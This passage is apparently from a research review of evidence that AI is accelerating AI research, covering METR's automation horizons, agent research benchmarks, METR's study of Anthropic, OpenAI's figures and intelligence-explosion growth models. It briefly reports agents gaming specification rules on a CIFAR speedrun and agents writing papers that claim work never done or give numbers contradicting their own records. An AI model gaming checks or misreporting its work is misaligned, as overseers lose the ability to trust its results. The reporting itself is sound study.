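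Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He or she described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs."

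The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the largest of these figures is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labor that people put into the contest. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, so a better setup could lower those costs, but METR doubts that it would raise the total gain much.

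If agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, the curves might never cross. There would then be no horizon, because there would be no budget at which a company would do better to switch to people. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as full automation under many definitions. It would mean much less if it happened only on a single contest, since people would still have to choose what to optimize.

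### Newer models on fixed scores

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all released after the models it used. A related test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), included all three and covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents had to reduce the number of training steps NanoGPT needs to reach a fixed loss, starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600.

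| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

This was an easier task than METR's, because the agents were catching up with people instead of starting at the human record. None found a fundamentally new method, and they may have remembered some published ones. In an earlier trial, METR started Opus 4.7 from a 2024 record and found that it applied later improvements from memory.

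Almost all the models in Prime Intellect's runs produced similar ideas. The best ones differed by repeating borderline experiments with new random seeds and retesting old changes whenever the rest of the program changed. Doing well on a fixed score therefore already depends partly on research judgment.

The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable also beat the human record for training a CIFAR-10 image classifier, cutting the time from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already tried and failed to improve on the record. However, people had to regrade Fable's solution substantially because it had also exploited loopholes in the rules. METR's horizons therefore probably understate what current models with a given score can do.

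### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton University, tested open-ended research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished conference submissions. Each submission's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the submissions are unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

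For each of two research questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and separate GPU time for experiments. The first question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

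The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents went wrong when they began testing those hypotheses. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped hypotheses when the results were weak. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then used the remaining days to write a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. The reviewer called it "a huge leap" to draw that general conclusion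 from a few failed attempts.

Feedback made little difference. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticized, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study. Both agents had more than half of their credits left at the end, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

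Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control, which could have influenced the design. The agents had to write a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting a negative result. These limits create more uncertainty about how often agents would fail on other questions than about the quality of these two papers. Most of the AI reviewers also rejected the papers.

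The age of the main model, Opus 4.8, matters at least as much for a forecast. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Results from autumn 2026

By October 2026, the best models could design experiments for a fixed problem at least as well as human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight problems included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt was given 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and models were compared with the best human attempt.

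A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, o1 had 0.07 and Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. In early 2025, skeptics on LessWrong saw almost no improvement in research judgment up to o1, which others disputed. These results help to settle that disagreement. The multiplier had risen little up to o1, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

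Several details make the result less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The newest models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their lead in final quality has grown slowly. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance, whereas the strongest human experts measured random variation at the start.

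Jaffe and Sherburn also found no invented component in 540 solutions by models. But the human experts' solutions contained none either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention. Models have found new algorithms where a computer can check the answer, as with 3-SAT.

The models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts was unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores. In both versions, people had chosen the problems.

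In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another agent then ran all the experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would suggest.

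The models were less good at picking the best of their own ideas. The experiment they ranked first was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment they had written down first was the favorite about as often. Kanke had no human judges or human comparison group, so the study can't show whether researchers would have chosen better. Poor ranking does little harm when proposing and running five experiments costs about $15, but it does much more when a company has to choose one method for a full-size training run.

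*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by agents with papers that people later published in the same four fields. The agents were better at finding the general directions people took than at turning them into similar concrete approaches. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, though, because a good idea that nobody else had would count as a mismatch.

Agents also have to report their results accurately for others to build on them. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the agents had usually claimed work they never did or given numbers that contradicted their own records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Opus 5.5's, but none from the other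 six agents passed. The news site Inc. Russia reports that the problems came from fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and that GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so it may have favored its own.

### Which parts of research are open to automated search

The autumn results add experiment design to the tasks that agents can do, provided that people supply the problem and a quick, reliable score. They don't show that agents can choose the question or recognize that a whole approach has failed.

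| Part of research | Open to automated search in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Yes |
| Improving a given score | Yes, mostly by tuning and combining known methods |
| Designing experiments for a fixed problem | Yes with a quick score, probably less well without one |
| Proposing small follow-up studies | Yes, though many are obvious |
| Choosing which idea deserves an expensive test | Not reliably |
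| Choosing the main question and abandoning a failed approach | Not on current evidence, which comes mainly from Opus 4.8 |

OpenAI's experience fits this division. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, according to the company's researchers, the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people.

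The shift could still speed up research considerably. If agents did 50% of the work ten times faster, and adding experiment design raised that share to 70%, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 times to 2.7 times. These shares are illustrative. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

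## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

A company can estimate the overall effect without knowing those shares by checking whether its models are improving faster than they used to. Anthropic and OpenAI both shared such figures in late 2026. An outside investigation of Anthropic found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change.

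### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It presented the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

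METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR describing this access as unprecedented. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Steady progress appears on the index as a straight line. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

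METR's wider judgment also draws on interviews and data that it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

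The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate.

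### Why compute growth doesn't explain the change

METR had data on training compute in each area of Anthropic's work, and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, which would improve its models even without other changes, but steady growth in compute contributes equally to the old and new rates of improvement. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster.

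If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Suppose that before October 2025, effective compute doubled 3.62 times a year, with 2.04 doublings from compute and 1.58 from algorithms, as in the earlier example of 3-fold algorithmic progress. Multiplying the total by 1.9 gives 6.88 doublings a year. Compute still supplies 2.04 of these, which leaves 4.84 for algorithms, about 3.1 times the earlier rate.

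METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. In the example, the rate of algorithmic progress rose by 3.26 doublings a year, of which AI would supply 2.61. Without AI's contribution, the rate would now be 2.23 doublings a year instead of 4.84, so the research speed-up from AI is 4.84/2.23, or about 2.2. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, with AI's share kept at 80%.

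| Capability growth compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with before | Research speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 |
| 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 2.2 |
| 3 times | 5.6 times | 2.9 |

If algorithms had previously improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the speed-up in the third row would be 1.9. The estimate of about 2 therefore depends little on the disputed size of past algorithmic progress, though it does depend on the 80% figure. It leaves out whatever help AI gave before October 2025, and it counts everything except training compute as algorithmic progress, including any gain from letting models work longer on each answer.

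### How METR arrived at the 80%

The acceleration in late 2025 is hard to interpret. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part at first, and that AI's share grew later. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that covered the study in its podcast, a wave of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being a cause, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since much else changed at Anthropic in the same months.

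Most of the remaining evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks among the missing items. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be the most useful to a forecaster, because they would replace the assumed rates in the calculation above.

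METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. No outsider can repeat the analysis that produced the 80% figure, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

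### Assistance to people

Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important improvements to model training by itself, but it was not yet doing so. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by 80,000 Hours, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year, though people still supervised that work.

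The study therefore doesn't measure automated search in the sense of a program that proposes, tests and selects candidates without help, but the working methods overlap. One researcher told METR about finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this account, Claude tries the ideas, while people supply at least some of them and judge the results. Being able to test more candidates with less effort is also the main advantage of automated search.

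Skeptics argue that systems without general ability could at most double the pace of research. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is close to that limit, and people there still made the main decisions. But the estimate's range is too wide to show whether the limit holds.

### Challenges to the 1.9

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though 80,000 Hours reports that almost all were around 2.

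The most specific objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because companies increase the size of their largest runs in steps. A period that includes a big step will show fast progress even if compute grows steadily over many years. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR was mistaken, but it doesn't help outsiders choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

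METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, so that part of its recent gain was catching up with competitors. In that case, 1.9 would overstate the effect on the frontier. Or competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was and mean that 1.4 understates the effect. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced by it.

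The index could also understate progress, because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their maximum scores, which makes further gains harder to see. Mathematics scores, for instance, have barely accelerated, even though AI began to solve famous open problems in the same period.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, and one of its safety commitments depends on them. Its safety policy calls for stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its progress by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called exceeding a factor of 2 plausible in a private version of the same document, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought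 its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

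On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In the statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. That supports METR's conclusion, although Anthropic was judging largely from the same internal data.

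### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI has published more about daily research work than about the overall pace of progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and each running more experiments, but the company cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

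Experiment counts are especially hard to interpret because, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, running more experiments means making each one smaller. Running more is clearly a gain only when the extra experiments use chips that would otherwise sit idle or replace wasteful experiments.

The company's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

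| Kind of work | Share that agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Part of the improvement since March may come from a change in the mix of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have learned which work to give to agents. Suppose monitoring made up 20% of the tasks at first and serving code the other 80%. At the rates in the table, agents would finish 36% overall. If researchers later split their requests evenly between the two, agents would finish 52% without improving at either.

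Use of the agents has grown quickly. iXBT reports that the median researcher's daily use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, when the top tenth used about $23,000 or more a day. Each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for every calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, so eight hours of an agent's work count the same whether the task succeeds or fails.

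OpenAI also asked its staff where the core ideas behind its newest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of these researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

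These recollections come from a few people, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. They suggest that AI contributed something to ideas in pre-training, where a better method directly reduces the compute needed. But researchers also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that someone had to check before scaling it up.

### Why OpenAI's acceleration looks smaller

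OpenAI's report includes its own version of Epoch AI's index. The frontier on OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is only 1.17 times as fast as Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the estimate | METR, with company data | OpenAI |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Comparison | Anthropic's own earlier progress | Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 |
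| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| Estimated share due to AI | About 80% of the acceleration | None given |

The baseline explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's 14 points a year is the rate after reasoning models arrived, when progress was already faster. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, several months before they arrived. In the best fit from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the new trend was two to three times as steep as the old one, which would put the old rate at about 5 to 7 points a year. The average over METR's 19 months would then be roughly 11 points a year, and OpenAI's 16.4 would be about 1.5 times as fast. This conversion is rough and ignores the sudden jump that came with reasoning models, which would raise the average and reduce the ratio.

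The two comparisons also have different subjects. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas OpenAI's figure covers its own models and the figure of 14 covers the whole industry. A company that starts behind and catches up can improve much faster than the frontier. METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 is the fairer comparison for OpenAI's figure, and it is close to the adjusted 1.5.

Unreleased models probably matter too. Including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9, and an index that covers only a company's public releases will leave out its latest progress.

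Finally, the indexes may contain different tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and other agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. If coding ability has accelerated and mathematics scores have not, the same models would show different trends on the two indexes. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents do more to speed up AI research, but its emphasis on agent tasks also makes it a narrower measure of general progress.

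Together, these differences could account for most of the gap between 1.9 and 1.17. They don't show which company's research has sped up more. For the frontier as a whole, the published scores seem to support an estimate of about 1.4 better than one of 1.9.

### Public data and reasoning models

In April 2026, before METR's study, Epoch AI attributed an acceleration in public data to reasoning models. It had found faster progress in its Capabilities Index, in the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, and in an index of mathematics benchmarks. People invented the training method behind reasoning models, so acceleration from that method is not evidence that AI was speeding up research.

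The same explanation doesn't fit the dates of Anthropic's results well. OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024 and Anthropic's first reasoning model in February 2025, both well inside METR's comparison period, but the change METR measured came later, in October 2025. A delayed effect is still possible, because developers kept applying the method to more kinds of task. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also get more from a fixed amount of reasoning training by writing better problems for it. AI may have helped write those problems, in which case the two explanations overlap.

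In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued, among other things, that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, according to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's study is the best reply to that claim, but it relies on internal models and data that Naam could not have seen.

### Code output

Before METR's study, the most widely discussed evidence was how much code Anthropic's staff produced. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company says it does not reward people for writing more lines.

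METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that even so, Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. The title of his note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, refers to the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. A logarithm can arise, for example, if people write the most useful code first and the value of an extra line falls in inverse proportion to how much code they already have. Eight times as much code is then worth 1 + ln 8, or 3.1, times as much. If code provided half the value of a researcher's work and the rest stayed the same, that work would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 2.08, or about 2.0, times as much.

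Kwa also lists ways the inference could fail. AI might write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Researchers might use AI to write code that they enjoy writing but that adds nothing to their research. Or AI might mostly speed up the writing of minor code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If all the extra code at Anthropic were of this minor kind, eight times as much code would be worth between 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 and 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as much as the original amount.

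When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs compute. Kwa guesses that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55, so doubling researchers' productivity would make research only about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa therefore saw no contradiction between his estimate and Anthropic's statement at the time that the overall speed-up was "well short of" 2.

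### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. By Kwa's relation, a true 12-fold gain would make research as a whole about 4 times as fast, above the top of METR's range.

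METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and because an individual's gain on the tasks they happen to do doesn't translate into a gain for the company. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one may honestly report a tenfold improvement, even if the other nine were barely worth making. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

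An earlier figure drew similar doubts. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos made its technical staff about 4 times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this claim, taken literally, means the company would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

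OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. This is a better question because it forced them to weigh the agents against people and compute. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If a team with 60% of its people and the agents is as good as a full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. By Kwa's relation, that would speed up research as a whole by about a third. The question is still hypothetical, and managers rarely make such trades. But the answer is far below 12, which suggests that the wording of a survey matters a lot.

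### Trials with software developers

METR's distrust of self-reports goes back to a randomized trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is for models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR's newer data, mentioned in its February progress report (METR 2026), pointed towards a speed-up, but the experiment had become hard to run. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit.

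## Whether faster research sustains itself

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress at a company. The better algorithms then give the company more or better AI researchers. Without new chips or human staff, progress keeps speeding up only if those AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Forecasters call this continued acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

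### The growth model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply a standard economic model of research to this question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its simplest form, the model is

A = c × Q^r

where A is the efficiency of AI software, Q is all the research effort so far, c is a constant and r is the returns to research. Doubling Q multiplies A by 2^r. To double A, researchers must therefore multiply Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Improvements get harder to find at any positive value of r.

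Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers run at once, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1 if r is above 1, and above 1 if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and the first doubling takes two papers, or two months. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter, and an unlimited number of them would fit into eight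 months. The value of r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

The next table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Gain in efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 98 days | 47 times |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 4,600 times |
| 1.5 | 24 days | 12 days | Infinite after 145 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 5 days | Infinite after 81 days |

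The infinite gains are a sign that the model no longer holds. Physics limits what a fixed stock of chips can do, so r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is.

The first row matters for forecasts because progress can fade and still be very fast for a while. A 47-fold gain in one year is larger than the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute from hardware and a threefold algorithmic gain combined. That 47-fold gain depends on the assumed 30-day start, which is at the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess of a month or two.

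Crossing the threshold also makes little difference at first if r is only slightly above 1. The pace of progress doubles each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(r/(r − 1)). At r = 1.07, that factor is about 40,000, so the pace would look almost steady for a long time.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is roughly the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency growth to get about 2.5-fold a year and put the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold a year. That gives r = 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

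The table adds other estimates that Forethought and Tadepalli collected. Two come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI, cited by Forethought) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
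| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | None given |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | None given |
| Mainly language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson started from the vision estimate of 1.4. That estimate leaves out post-training and new capabilities, which they thought could each raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. These adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes both fading and explosive progress.

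The measurements are weak. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of research papers miss ideas from other fields, while counts of company staff miss research done elsewhere. Tadepalli had to combine staff growth since late 2022 with a main efficiency estimate that covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Most of the other estimates concern training efficiency, but how many AI systems a company can run as researchers depends on how efficiently they run once trained.

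The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, r is 0.8 if efficiency grows 2-fold a year, 1.3 if it grows 3-fold and 2.7 if it grows 10-fold. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress sustains itself, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

### Epoch AI's objection

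Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that the published estimates of r contain two large errors in opposite directions. Several rely on a figure of 3-fold algorithmic progress a year, while Ho's best guess is 10-fold. With research effort unchanged, that correction would multiply r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

The second error makes r too high. The estimates attribute the whole efficiency gain to research effort, or to a mix of effort and experiment compute. But some of the gain came from using existing methods, such as the transformer, in larger training runs, where they have a bigger advantage. Research on a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat that part of the gain.

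One of Tadepalli's four inputs, taken from the first version of the Gundlach study, shows how large this correction could be. That version found a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6, or 9% a year. Using that rate alone would make r about 0.1. This is an extreme case, because it doesn't count the invention of the transformer as research progress and omits post-training.

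Ho is unsure of the net effect of the two corrections, but he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to. He gives roughly a 15% chance that, after AI research is automated, software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year.

One reply is that researchers chose methods suited to larger runs because their companies kept buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that with a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would look for methods that make better use of smaller runs. The historical data can't show how many such methods exist, since the leading companies had little reason to look for them.

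### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of r = 1 applies only if AI does all the work. Suppose AI does 80% of it and makes that part ten times as fast. By the formula behind the skeptics' twofold limit, research as a whole goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6

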